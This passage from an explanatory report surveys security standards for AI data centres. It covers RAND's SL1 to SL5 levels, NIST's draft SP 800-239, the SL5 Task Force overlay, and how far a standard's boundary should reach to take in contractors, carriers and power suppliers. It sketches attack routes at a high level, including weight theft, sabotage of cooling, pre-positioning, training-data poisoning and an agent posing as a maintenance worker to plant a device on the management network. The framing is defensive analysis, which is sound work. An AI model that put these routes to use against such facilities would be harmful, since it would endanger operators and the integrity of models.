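# Cybersecurity standards for AI data centres, their contractors, communications links and edge devices

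## What an AI data centre contains, who attacks it and what a security standard does

An AI data centre is a facility mainly for training or running artificial intelligence models on large numbers of accelerators, the graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips that do the arithmetic. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that a model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which is reason enough for criminals, rival companies and foreign governments to break in. Governments may also want to sabotage the work inside or switch the machines off.

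Many routes of attack on an AI data centre start outside the building. A facility depends on contractors, equipment makers, telephone and internet carriers, and suppliers of power and water. Firewalls and remote-access gateways connect its network to the internet. All of these are "adjacent infrastructure", meaning systems and organisations outside the facility that have access to it or that it cannot run without. A security baseline, the minimum set of safeguards that every facility of a given class must have, would leave these routes open if it covered only the building itself.

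*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) found a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices made for AI data centres. The paper, numbered SP 800-239, is a first draft from the US standards agency NIST, whose information technology laboratory wrote it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). NIST took public comments on it from 27 July to 25 September 2026. It is the clearest public description of what an AI data centre contains.

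### Four zones and the building around them

Guo and Tomlinson borrow their map from high-performance computing, the supercomputers on which scientists run simulations, and divide the facility into four zones.

The computing zone holds the servers with the accelerators. Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and another network joins the racks, so that tens of thousands of accelerators can work on one model. While they work, the model's weights are held in memory packaged beside each accelerator. At this scale hardware breaks daily, sometimes hourly, and one failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Operators therefore save copies of the model's state at intervals, called checkpoints, so that the run can restart from the latest one.

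The data storage zone holds checkpoints, finished weights and training data. It is partly open to the outside because it takes in data from external systems and sometimes shares models with outside parties.

Users and administrators log in through the access zone. An AI gateway in this zone receives requests to the models, passes each to a suitable server and returns the reply. Separate data transfer machines move large datasets in and out. Guo and Tomlinson regard this zone as more exposed than a supercomputer's access zone because it does more and deals with more outsiders. They mention limiting how fast the zone's gateways can pass data in high-security facilities.

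Administrators use the management zone to configure the machines, schedule jobs, control accounts and watch the logs. Each server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that can restart the machine, change its start-up settings and load new firmware whatever the operating system is doing. A separate management network connects the zone to these controllers. Whoever controls the management zone has power over the other three zones, though it may hold little worth stealing itself.

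A training job uses all four zones. Data enters through a transfer machine in the access zone and goes into storage. A scheduler in the management zone assigns accelerators to the job. The computing zone reads the data, adjusts the weights over weeks or months and writes checkpoints back to storage. Once the company releases the model, the gateway sends customers' questions to accelerators that hold a copy of the weights, and those copies stay in use as long as the service runs.

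All of this depends on the building's transformers, batteries, generators, chillers, pumps, door locks and cameras. The computers that run such equipment are called operational technology, or OT. Guo and Tomlinson leave OT to a separate effort, along with the site perimeter, the supply chain and the staff, though they note that an attack on power or cooling can take the service down.

### What is worth attacking

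Most writing on the subject starts with the weights. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, gave two reasons for doing so in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that shaped much of the later debate. First, the weights are the product of everything expensive that went into a model, and a thief could run a stolen copy for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Second, defenders have some chance of restricting access to the weights, because those of a leading model run to terabytes and few jobs require anyone to read the whole file. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that whoever holds the weights can also remove the developer's safety training.

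Checkpoints should have the same protection as the finished model but may not always get it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, so one from the last days of a run should be worth nearly as much as the finished model. Training produces many checkpoints, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to bypass a security system.

Algorithms, meaning the methods and know-how that reduce the cost of training or improve models, are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which compounds to a factor of roughly 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)). Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one working model, a stolen method improves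 every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. A method can also be small enough to leak in conversation. Experts at the RAND workshop thought an overheard phone call could have leaked even the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models.

Much training data comes from public sources or commercial brokers, which makes it less valuable to a thief, though datasets that a company has collected and cleaned at great expense are more valuable. The larger worry is probably poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data to change the model.

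Faulty chips and attackers can also compromise the integrity of a training run. Guo and Tomlinson describe chips that pass the factory's tests but later return wrong results without warning, a fault known as silent data corruption. They also cite research in which attackers disturbed the memory of GPUs and substantially degraded a model's accuracy. If a model comes out worse than expected, the operator may therefore struggle to tell whether the cause is a bad chip, bad data, a mistaken design choice or an attack.

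The last target is the supply of computing. An attacker can cut it off without stealing or altering a model, by flooding the gateway with requests that need heavy computation or by stopping the cooling pumps.

### Theft, sabotage and waiting

States attack these assets with several aims, including theft and sabotage. Thieves want to copy the weights, checkpoints, algorithms and any valuable data, usually without the owner noticing. Sabotage threatens the training data, the integrity of the training run and the supply of computing power. It can be obvious, as when the cooling fails, or so subtle that its only visible effect is that the victim falls behind.

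Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system so as to disrupt it later. It mainly threatens the supply of computing, but also the integrity of future training runs. Until the attacker acts, no theft or damage reveals the intrusion. The foothold may also be in a pump controller or a carrier's router that holds no AI data, where people protecting model weights would not think to look. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undetected for years.

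Which aim matters most is open to argument. A rival state gains less from stealing models if its own are already about as good. Thiergart argues that sabotage then becomes more attractive. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, each advance may speed up the next, and a country that loses some weeks or months at the wrong moment might never catch up. Thiergart concedes that nobody knows how long a setback would have to be to have this effect. The argument depends on a forecast of how fast automated research will move, but it explains why a standard that only prevents copying could fail to protect against what a hostile state wants to do.

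Different attacks also need different defences. RAND recommends limiting outgoing bandwidth at its higher security levels because this slows the theft of weights. If a set of weights fills two terabytes and the only line out of the storage system carries ten megabits per second, copying the weights would take more than 18 days, long enough for somebody to notice. A training method a few hundred lines long would pass through the same line in a fraction of a second. The limit also would not stop a command to shut down the chillers, which travels inwards, probably over another network. RAND's interviewees disagreed about the limit even as a defence against the theft of weights. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

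### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly rate a facility's resistance to such attackers on the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which runs from SL1 to SL5. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five classes by how many people and how much time and money they have, and used the experts' views to score how feasible each method was for each class. They then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Each level also includes all the countermeasures from the levels below it.

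| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of one operation | Some measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, fairly regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
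| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, special hardware for all external interfaces |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

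The steps between security levels are uneven. The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5, while the level of assurance drops. RAND defines the lower four levels by what a system "can likely thwart", but SL5 by what it "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type. Insiders don't fit the table well, because a disgruntled researcher has little money and needs little to mount an attack. RAND grouped them with the syndicates because defending against either costs about the same.

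A state that has already paid for its tools and its network of compromised machines can reuse them at little extra cost, so it may not need to spend $10 million each time it runs an operation budgeted at that amount.

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how much protection the higher levels would give. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

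In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since begun to write down what SL5 would involve. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Their preliminary draft of March 2026 gives the current description of the top attacker, an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. The attackers work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use access that their state has built up over decades.

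Thiergart and colleagues also extend the level to cover sabotage and loss of service, and to protect research code and the inputs and outputs of models. RAND's 2024 report dealt with the theft of weights and left the integrity and availability of models out of scope. Its 2026 report on algorithms likewise concentrates on leaks. So a claim based on RAND's original benchmarks that a company "is at SL3" is about protection against theft, and is almost no evidence of whether a state could ruin a training run or cut the power.

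### Where the companies stand

There is little public evidence of which security levels AI companies have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on SL4 and some well behind. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies use internally, put the leading companies broadly at SL3 and credited Anthropic with a few measures closer to SL4. These included a rule that only approved programs may run and a limit on outgoing data, although the network enforces that limit and SL4 calls for hardware to do so.

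Anthropic has published more about its security than most companies. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes defences for model weights against non-state attackers, which fits the SL3 estimate. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, gives the company's goal as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". That wording does not correspond to any RAND level, and "most attackers" could easily exclude the ones that matter here. Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry is higher. Its February 2026 policy names SL4, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

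The roadmap also gives some idea of how hard the next steps are. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped air-gapped working environments, which have no connection to outside networks, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Its work on the prototypes had gone mostly into measuring how much they reduced productivity, and it had not focused on comparable physical security. The October update added data-centre physical security to a list of improvements due by July 2027.

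Anthropic considers it plausible that AI systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company approaching that point as a primary case for SL5, which they hope to make available by 2028 or 2029. If both sets of dates hold, these systems will exist at least a year before the protection designed for them is available.

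### From a safeguard to a rule

A security level describes an outcome, and facilities need written requirements to achieve it. Several kinds of document contain such requirements, and they are easy to confuse. They can all be illustrated with one safeguard, which requires a second authorised person to approve any copying of model weights out of storage.

Two-party authorisation by itself is a control, meaning one specific safeguard. It protects against employees who are dishonest or have been tricked or blackmailed by an outsider. It does much less against an attacker who has taken over the software that records the approvals. A company can adopt a control without a standard requiring it, and Anthropic included two-party authorisation among the protections it described in 2025.

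A catalogue is a long list of controls from which organisations choose, and they may leave out any of them without breaking a rule. The best known is NIST's SP 800-53, which covers all kinds of information systems. Because a catalogue has to suit a tax office as well as a laboratory, its version of the safeguard would require two authorised people to approve certain actions but let each organisation specify which ones.

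A baseline decides for the operator which safeguards to use. One example is FedRAMP High, a set of controls for cloud services that handle some of the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. RAND included compliance with it in SL4. A baseline for AI data centres might require every facility that holds weights of this class to involve two authorised people in each export. The operator could still choose how to meet that requirement.

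An overlay adapts an existing catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST has one for supercomputers, SP 800-234, and Guo and Tomlinson intend to draw on it for AI data centres. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, so that a security team which already uses the catalogue sees only what is new or different. Their draft fills in the blank with "Dual authorization for critical operations involving covered models". "Covered models" are those the organisation itself has designated as needing SL5 protection, so a company that designated none would have no operations requiring dual authorisation under this entry.

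SP 800-239 is voluntary guidance for private companies, and NIST does not penalise those that ignore it. Its nearest equivalent to the safeguard is a recommendation that a human give final approval to critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. It does not specify a second approver.

RAND's levels are close to guidance. The SL3 benchmark includes "multiparty authorization", but RAND offered its benchmarks to inform security teams' decisions and described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two companies could both claim SL3 in good faith and mean different things by it.

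A binding rule is one that somebody can enforce. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already covers AI data centres, because it applies to personal data in training sets and regulators can fine those who break it. Written as a binding rule, the safeguard would require an operator holding weights of a stated class to get approval from two authorised persons before exporting them, keep a record of each approval for inspectors, and pay a penalty if it fails to do either. The technical content is nearly the same as in the control, but the rule adds a named party who must comply, evidence that an outsider can check, and a consequence for failing to comply. A contract can bind in a similar way, and can oblige a supplier to pass the same terms on to its subcontractors, which is known as flow-down. A further RAND study, which examined compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear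 power, chemicals and health care, found that effective regimes also need an institution with the leadership and capacity to run them.

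## Where the protected system should end

A rule requiring two people to approve every export of model weights protects only the systems it covers, so someone has to specify which systems those are. This is difficult for an AI data centre because the company that runs the models may not own the building, and some of the people who can switch off the machines may never enter it.

A standard could define its boundary by ownership, site or reach. A boundary based on ownership would cover whatever the operator owns, while one based on site would cover everything inside the fence, no matter who owns it. A boundary based on reach would cover every system and organisation, wherever it is, that has access to the assets or can stop the facility, so it would include adjacent infrastructure as well as the facility itself.

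### One campus, three boundaries

Suppose an AI company rents a hall on a campus and fills it with its own servers. The landlord owns the building, the door locks, the cameras, the chillers and the backup generators. A contractor looks after the chillers, and its engineers log in to the controllers from their own office. The AI company's administrators reach the management network from an operations room 300 kilometres away. The electricity company owns a substation inside the fence and operates it from a distant control centre. Two carriers each bring in a fibre-optic cable, and either cable could carry all the site's traffic alone.

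| Part of the campus | Ownership rule | Site rule | Reach rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's servers | In | In | In |
| Landlord's locks, cameras, chillers and generators | Out | In | In |
| Cooling contractor's office and remote login | Out | Out | In |
| AI company's remote operations room | In | Out | In |
| Substation | Out | In | In |
| Electricity company's control centre | Out | Out | In |
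| The two carriers' networks | Out | Only the equipment on site | Depends on the wording |

The ownership rule is the easiest to comply with because the operator needs nobody else's cooperation. But an intruder who takes over the landlord's lock system can open the server hall even if the operator complies fully. And if the operator sold its servers to a finance firm and leased them back, the standard would no longer cover the machines holding the model weights, even though nothing physical had changed.

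The site rule covers the locks, the chillers and the substation, and an inspector can check it by walking round the fence. It leaves out the operations room, where a laptop stolen from an administrator could give an attacker control of every server in the hall. It also leaves out the contractor's office and the control centre from which somebody could open the substation's breakers. The rule gives companies an incentive to move work off the site to avoid the requirements.

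The reach rule covers all of these, but it needs careful wording. Read literally, it leaves out both carriers, because neither can stop the facility alone while the other's cable can take over the traffic. That is true even if the cables share a duct and one cut would sever both. A sensible version would cover any group of systems that an attacker could disable together to stop the facility. It would also have to specify a period of time, since the generators can replace the substation only until their fuel runs out. Finally, it would need a limit on how far it follows suppliers. The cooling contractor probably buys its email and password management from other companies, which have suppliers of their own, and the chain could extend through much of the economy.

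Even then, the rule would miss outsiders who can't harm the system directly but could help an attacker. A background-check company, for example, may know which of the operator's engineers are in debt. It has no access to the model weights or the power supply, but a foreign intelligence service would find its files useful.

### The cheapest route

The argument for a wide boundary assumes that attackers take the easiest route to what they want, that hardening the building makes only direct attacks harder, and that some systems outside the building offer easier routes. If all of this is true, then past a certain point spending more on the building adds no security, and a standard has to address the outside systems too.

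Some invented costs make this concrete. Let a direct attack on the facility cost 50 units. Stealing a cooling contractor's account costs 5 and breaking into a network gateway costs 8, but either way the attacker must then spend another 10 to cross the barriers inside the facility, such as separate networks and extra logins. The cheapest attack then costs

min(50, 5 + 10, 8 + 10) = 15.

| What the defenders change | Direct attack | Contractor's account | Gateway | Cheapest attack |
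|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Double the cost of a direct attack | 100 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Double the cost of stealing the account | 50 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Double the cost of both outside break-ins | 50 | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| Double the internal barriers | 50 | 25 | 28 | 25 |

Doubling the cost of a direct attack has no effect, because nobody was going to attack directly. Securing only the contractor's account raises the attacker's cost by 3 units, at which point the attacker switches to the gateway. Doubling the internal barriers raises it by 10 and deters anyone willing to spend 15 but not 25. An attacker willing to spend 30 still gets in after any one of these changes.

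It is roughly true that attackers take the easiest route, counting money, time and the risk of getting caught. But they may take a harder route because they don't know of an easier one, or try several at once. A state that already has a foothold at a carrier can use that route with little extra money, time or risk, however hard it would be for other attackers.

Hardening the building sometimes reduces risks that start outside it. For example, guards who inspect contractors' laptops at the gate make it harder to attack the data centre through a contractor. But gate inspections don't protect against an engineer who logs in from an office, or a thief who has that engineer's password.

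The argument depends mostly on whether the outside routes exist and are cheaper than a direct attack. Public evidence shows that they exist. Guo and Tomlinson list contractors who abuse their access, components with hidden backdoors, and attackers who intercept traffic between data centres that are training a model together. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, an article from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, gives the example of Salt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that targets public telecommunications networks and private data centres in dozens of countries. But there seem to be no published figures comparing the cost of these routes into an AI data centre with the cost of a direct attack. The 5 and the 8 could therefore be badly wrong, and if outside break-ins cost 60, the building would be the right place to spend money.

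### Better barriers inside

A reader of the table's last row could object that the operator should ignore the contractors and build better barriers inside. To raise the cost of the cheapest attack to 25 by outside measures alone, the operator would have to add 10 to the cost of stealing the account and 7 to the cost of breaking into the gateway, 17 in all. Adding 10 to the cost of crossing the internal barriers has the same effect, and also works against every other outside route that crosses them, including routes nobody has thought of. Further increases keep raising the cost of the cheapest attack until the barriers cost 45 to cross. At that point, going through the contractor costs as much as attacking directly, and the building starts to matter again.

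Comer and Young's *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) outlines a special-purpose data centre with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site. It concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a similar approach for sites that run finished models. RAND thinks operators could build such sites today with proven technology. But the limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them a poor fit for general use, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

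The objection is largely right about theft, and internal barriers are probably the best thing to buy first. But a saboteur who only wants to stop the machines may not need to cross those barriers. If it takes 12 units of effort to take over the electricity company's control centre, tripling the barriers around the model weights doesn't make it harder to cut the power. That still takes 12 units, plus whatever is needed to outlast the generators.

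Some outsiders also have access behind the barriers already, such as the firm that installs the internal firewalls and the maker of the accelerators' firmware. A thief who breaks into one of these companies first doesn't have to cross the 10 barriers.

A training cluster is also hard to divide. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of gaps in existing standards, points out that the machines in a training cluster exchange extremely high volumes of data. This makes splitting the network into segments or inspecting its traffic less useful. The table leaves this problem out because it counts only what an attack costs the attacker. Doubling a training cluster's internal barriers could cost the defenders far more than securing a few contractors.

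In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues cut the whole network off from outside networks. Within it, they put the systems that directly handle weights in further isolated sections called Weight Enclaves, each of which has to fit in one facility. They warn that training a single model across several sites may be infeasible as a result, and they leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a capable state.

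Separation also changes which outsiders can reach the protected system. If the chillers on the invented campus sent their temperatures out through a one-way link and took commands only from a panel in the plant room, the contractor would no longer have a remote login. The contractor's office would then fall outside the boundary, although its engineers would still fall inside it when they visited. An operator can therefore shrink a wide boundary by cutting connections, so wider rules and stronger separation conflict less than they seem to. Thiergart and colleagues combine the two. Their network has no outside connections, but they apply all their requirements to remote offices and linked data centres, and want suppliers to pass requirements on to their subcontractors.

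### Spreading the effort thin

A wide boundary can overload the people who have to enforce it. Suppose ten security staff must assess 400 suppliers a year. If each works 46 weeks, they could spend just over one person-week on each supplier, but that would leave no time for the company's own servers.

The invented figures support the same conclusion. Suppose the campus has ten outside routes, the contractor's account is the easiest to attack, and the defenders can add 20 units of difficulty in total. If they spread the 20 evenly, each route becomes 2 units harder and the difficulty of the easiest attack rises from 15 to 17. If they put all 20 into the internal barriers, it rises to 35. Some suppliers won't cooperate anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that only a few companies make the key AI hardware, so buyers have little leverage over them.

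But a boundary determines only what an operator has to examine, and the operator can then treat each outsider differently. It can remove the outsider's access, limit what it can do, demand better security from it, or arrange to manage without it. Only the demand for better security takes much work outside the company. On the hypothetical campus, the operator might let the cooling contractor read temperatures but not change settings. It might encrypt everything sent over the carriers' cables, insist on separate ducts, and have the landlord keep several days' fuel in case the substation fails. The operations room would need the same protection as the hall, because an attacker there can do whatever an administrator can. Thiergart and colleagues allow for this sorting by having operators list their suppliers according to how critical they are.

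Sorting outsiders works only if the operator knows which ones are dangerous, and before an incident it may well guess wrong. A standard could reduce the guesswork by naming some that every operator must examine, such as anyone who can log in remotely to a controller. It could also limit coverage to suppliers who connect directly or whose failure would stop the site within a stated number of days. This would leave gaps further down the supply chain. On balance, those gaps seem acceptable because an inspector could check such a rule, and the alternatives leave out the contractor's login and the control centre altogether.

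### What existing documents cover

None of the widely used security standards draws its boundary this way for AI data centres. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, has controls for physical protection, staff and suppliers, but each organisation decides where its system ends. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, likewise lets an organisation define the scope of its management system. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls, but the company's management describes the system and can leave out the controls of some suppliers. An AI company could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a favourable SOC 2 report without anyone having checked its cooling contractor's security.

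TIA-942, a standard for data-centre buildings, comes close to the site rule. TIA says the current version sets requirements for power, cooling, telecommunications, fire protection, physical security and monitoring. Supply-chain security is in a separate TIA standard, SCS 9001, which requires organisations to assess the risk from each supplier.

ETSI, a European standards body, released *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033) on 2 June 2026. ETSI (2026) calls the specification a "systematic security baseline" for the platforms that host training and inference. Its boundary is narrow, covering a hardware layer, a layer of basic software such as the operating system, and a layer of tools for building AI applications. It is written for platform designers and applies in data centres and at edge computing sites,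 the smaller places that run models close to their users.

Within those limits, ETSI is often strict. Designers have to disable external hardware ports used for testing once the machine leaves the factory, forbid remote logins with full administrator rights, and make the machine verify its software as it starts. A platform that trains models must also be able to resume training after a fault or an attack. ETSI only recommends other measures, including intrusion detection and checking that a model is intact before it runs. The specification has no chapters on the site, power, contractors or staff. Its closest provision to cooling is a recommendation that the platform monitor the temperature and power of its accelerators and move work elsewhere if something looks wrong. If somebody sabotaged the chillers, such a platform would detect that its chips were hot and reduce its workload.

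The SL5 draft has the widest scope of the AI-specific documents, but Thiergart and colleagues present it as version 0.1 and far from complete. They want AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so they started with what takes years to prepare, such as construction, hardware procurement and staff vetting. They say SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which they plan to map in detail in later versions. For the buildings, they adapt ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for secret material. Their architecture covers networks, physical security, machines, personnel and the supply chain. It has no separate part for power, cooling and water, although one of the draft's aims is to keep the models available.

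Guo and Tomlinson limit SP 800-239 to the four zones of the computing environment and leave the rest, from the site perimeter to the staff, to a "correlative initiative". They then use "AI data center" and "AI data center computing environment" interchangeably, so readers who skip the introduction could easily miss the limit. A buyer who writes "AI data centre security according to SP 800-239" into a contract could miss it too.

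The draft discusses outside threats, with passages on suppliers, insiders (including contractors) and the links between sites, but its solutions chapter has no section on any of them. Some of the general measures in that chapter would help, such as continually checking every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already on the network, or using tamper-resistant chips to verify firmware before a server starts. But Guo and Tomlinson don't say how an operator should choose a contractor or what it should demand from a carrier.

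| Document | What it applies to | Site, power and cooling | Staff, contractors and suppliers | Written for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Any information system; the organisation sets the limits | Physical protection | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Security management; the organisation sets the scope | If within the scope | If within the scope | No |
| SOC 2 | A service company's system, as its management describes it | If within the description | Management may leave some suppliers out | No |
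| TIA-942 | The data-centre building and its services | Yes | Supply chain is in SCS 9001 | No |
| Guo and Tomlinson's SP 800-239 | The computing environment | Left to other work | Discussed as threats; left to other work | Yes |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | The computing platform's hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft | All facilities on the protected network | Secure construction; no separate part on power or cooling | Yes, including subcontractors | Yes |

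An operator could cover most of the invented campus by combining these documents, using TIA-942 for the building, SCS 9001 for the suppliers, and SP 800-53 for the computers and the operations room. But something that falls under more than one document could be missed. The contractor's login to the chillers, for example, is partly a matter for the building, partly for supplier management and partly for network security, so three different teams could each assume that another had dealt with it. TIA makes a related complaint about companies that manage quality and security through separate teams, although it has an interest in selling its standards as a set.

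### The gap analysis of February 2026

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published its gap analysis on 25 February 2026, five months before NIST's draft. Its researchers surveyed widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIST's frameworks for cybersecurity and AI risk, and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Each standard rests on assumptions about how the system is built, where a defender can enforce rules, and what a defender can see, and the researchers asked where those assumptions fail in an AI data centre.

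They concluded that the common standards work well in the settings they were designed for, and that many of their controls still apply to AI training. But because the standards were not designed for AI training, companies must either treat a training site like any other data centre or improvise their own controls, and outsiders have no consistent way to assess the result.

Most of the gaps they describe are inside the facility. Conventional defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving, but most of a training cluster's traffic stays within it, on links between accelerators that have no inspection points. An intruder can reach the whole cluster through the management network, and existing standards don't protect checkpoints well enough. Monitoring tools that suit an office network may not keep up with the data rates, and stopping a cluster to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing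 time.

Two gaps lie further out, in the supply chain and in protection against state attackers. The hardware and firmware come from a small number of suppliers, and the operator has to trust each additional component. Physical attacks, attacks on operational technology (OT) and emanations (stray signals that let a nearby listener reconstruct what a machine is processing) matter more when the adversary is a state. Standards for ordinary data centres rarely require enough protection against them.

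Until an AI-specific standard exists, the Foundation recommends starting from NIST's SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and recording where a training cluster needs something different. Operators should treat the management network as their most sensitive network, isolate it and vet the suppliers of its firmware. They should also agree on names for events such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a checkpoint, and prepare a response to each. The following month, Thiergart and colleagues released their own overlay on SP 800-53, which is an unusually demanding worked example of this approach.

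The Foundation's researchers simplified the problem by assuming a data centre with one owner and one tenant that only trains models. That was a reasonable way to start, but it leaves out much of what makes the boundary hard to draw. The invented campus has a landlord, so the analysis does not cover it, nor does it cover any site that serves customers. Guo and Tomlinson instead start from shared facilities, where tenants, model owners and the operator each have reason to distrust the other two. The Foundation's list of key gaps omits contractors' remote access and the carriers' networks. Existing standards may handle these adequately, or the researchers may have overlooked them because they assumed a self-contained site.

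### Whether NIST has finished

NIST does not appear to have finalised Guo and Tomlinson's draft of SP 800-239 by early December 2026, ten weeks after comments closed. The companion work on sites, OT, suppliers and personnel doesn't seem to have appeared either. The draft's publication history listed only the July version as of 24 August, while comments were still open.

NIST divides the work much as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* suggests that NIST's Computer Security Division, where Guo works, develop a standard with CAISI, where Tomlinson works, and the defence and homeland security departments. IAPS also wants governments to map the data-centre components that now come from China, which is part of the half of the work NIST has yet to publish.

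The best public clues to that half come from an online workshop that NIST held on 22 and 23 July 2026, days before it released the draft. The announcement, NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, lists the supply chain, OT, construction, power, and physical and personnel security among the topics. The agenda (NIST, 2026) includes a talk by Tomlinson called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", which sounds like the overall framework that the draft mentions as an ongoing effort. Jair Aguirre of RAND was to present an "SL3 Standard", and Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force was to present an overlay that adapts ICD 705 to AI data centres. Neither the CAISI framework nor RAND's standard seems to have been published.

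The agenda also lists a talk by Tom Green of the University of Bristol on adopting a general assessment framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, for a large AI supercomputer. The operators would not have to wait for an AI-specific standard, but they would have to work out for themselves how the general requirements apply.

NIST's other projects are unlikely to fill the gap. The slides of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) list planned overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents and the development of AI systems, but none for the facility. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST also announced in January that it would update its guide to OT security, but that guide covers OT in general.

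Meanwhile, companies may have to act on SP 800-239 before the companion work is ready. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised clients that the final text could enter government procurement terms, as earlier NIST publications have. It also noted that the draft describes security in a shared data centre as a joint responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, but places more emphasis on operators' obligations. If buyers adopt the publication that early, operators will have detailed expectations to meet for their gateways and servers, but no comparable ones for contractors who can turn off the chillers.

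## Contractors and the access they hold

Contractors are outside firms or individuals whose work gives them physical, remote or data access to the facility or its models, and some can turn off the chillers. Firms in the same trade can hold very different access, so rules written trade by trade would fit some of them poorly. One cooling firm might send an engineer twice a year, while another logs in to the controllers every night from its own office. An intruder in the second firm's computers could stop the chillers, while one in the first firm's would learn when the engineer is due.

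A standard can sort contractors by the kind of access they hold: physical entry, remote maintenance, administrative credentials, or access to data or models. A contractor with more than one kind needs the safeguards for each.

### Physical entry

Builders, cooling engineers, cleaners and guards have to enter the building. A foreign intelligence service could break into a maintenance firm's scheduling system and add an agent's name and photograph to a planned visit. The guards would check the agent against the list the firm sent and open the door. Left alone in the server hall for ten minutes, the agent could plug a device into a spare port on the management network, giving the service a connection that bypasses the firewall.

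Spies and criminals have posed as workers to plant surveillance devices inside buildings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite attackers who posed as janitors to install keystroke recorders at the bank Sumitomo Mitsui. They also cite Australian agents who posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor in 2004 and planted listening devices in the cabinet room.

Escorts keep a malicious contractor from working alone. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft requires them in Red Zones, the hardened rooms where people may store or process protected information. Anyone without the draft's highest clearance, including vendors, must be continuously escorted by someone who has it, and the operator must log everything the visitor does. A separate rule requires two authorised people to be present at all times, so that no insider works there unobserved. Having one contractor in the zone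 for 40 hours a week therefore takes at least 80 hours of cleared employees' time, equivalent to two full-time jobs.

Escorts are useful only if they can recognise when something is wrong. A security officer may not know what a normal repair to a pump controller looks like, so it helps if one of the two escorts does. Escorting is also impractical during construction, when hundreds of workers may be on site and there is nothing secret to guard yet. But a microphone hidden in a wall at that stage will still be there when the servers arrive. The operator therefore has to control who builds the sensitive rooms and inspect those rooms before moving in.

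### Remote maintenance

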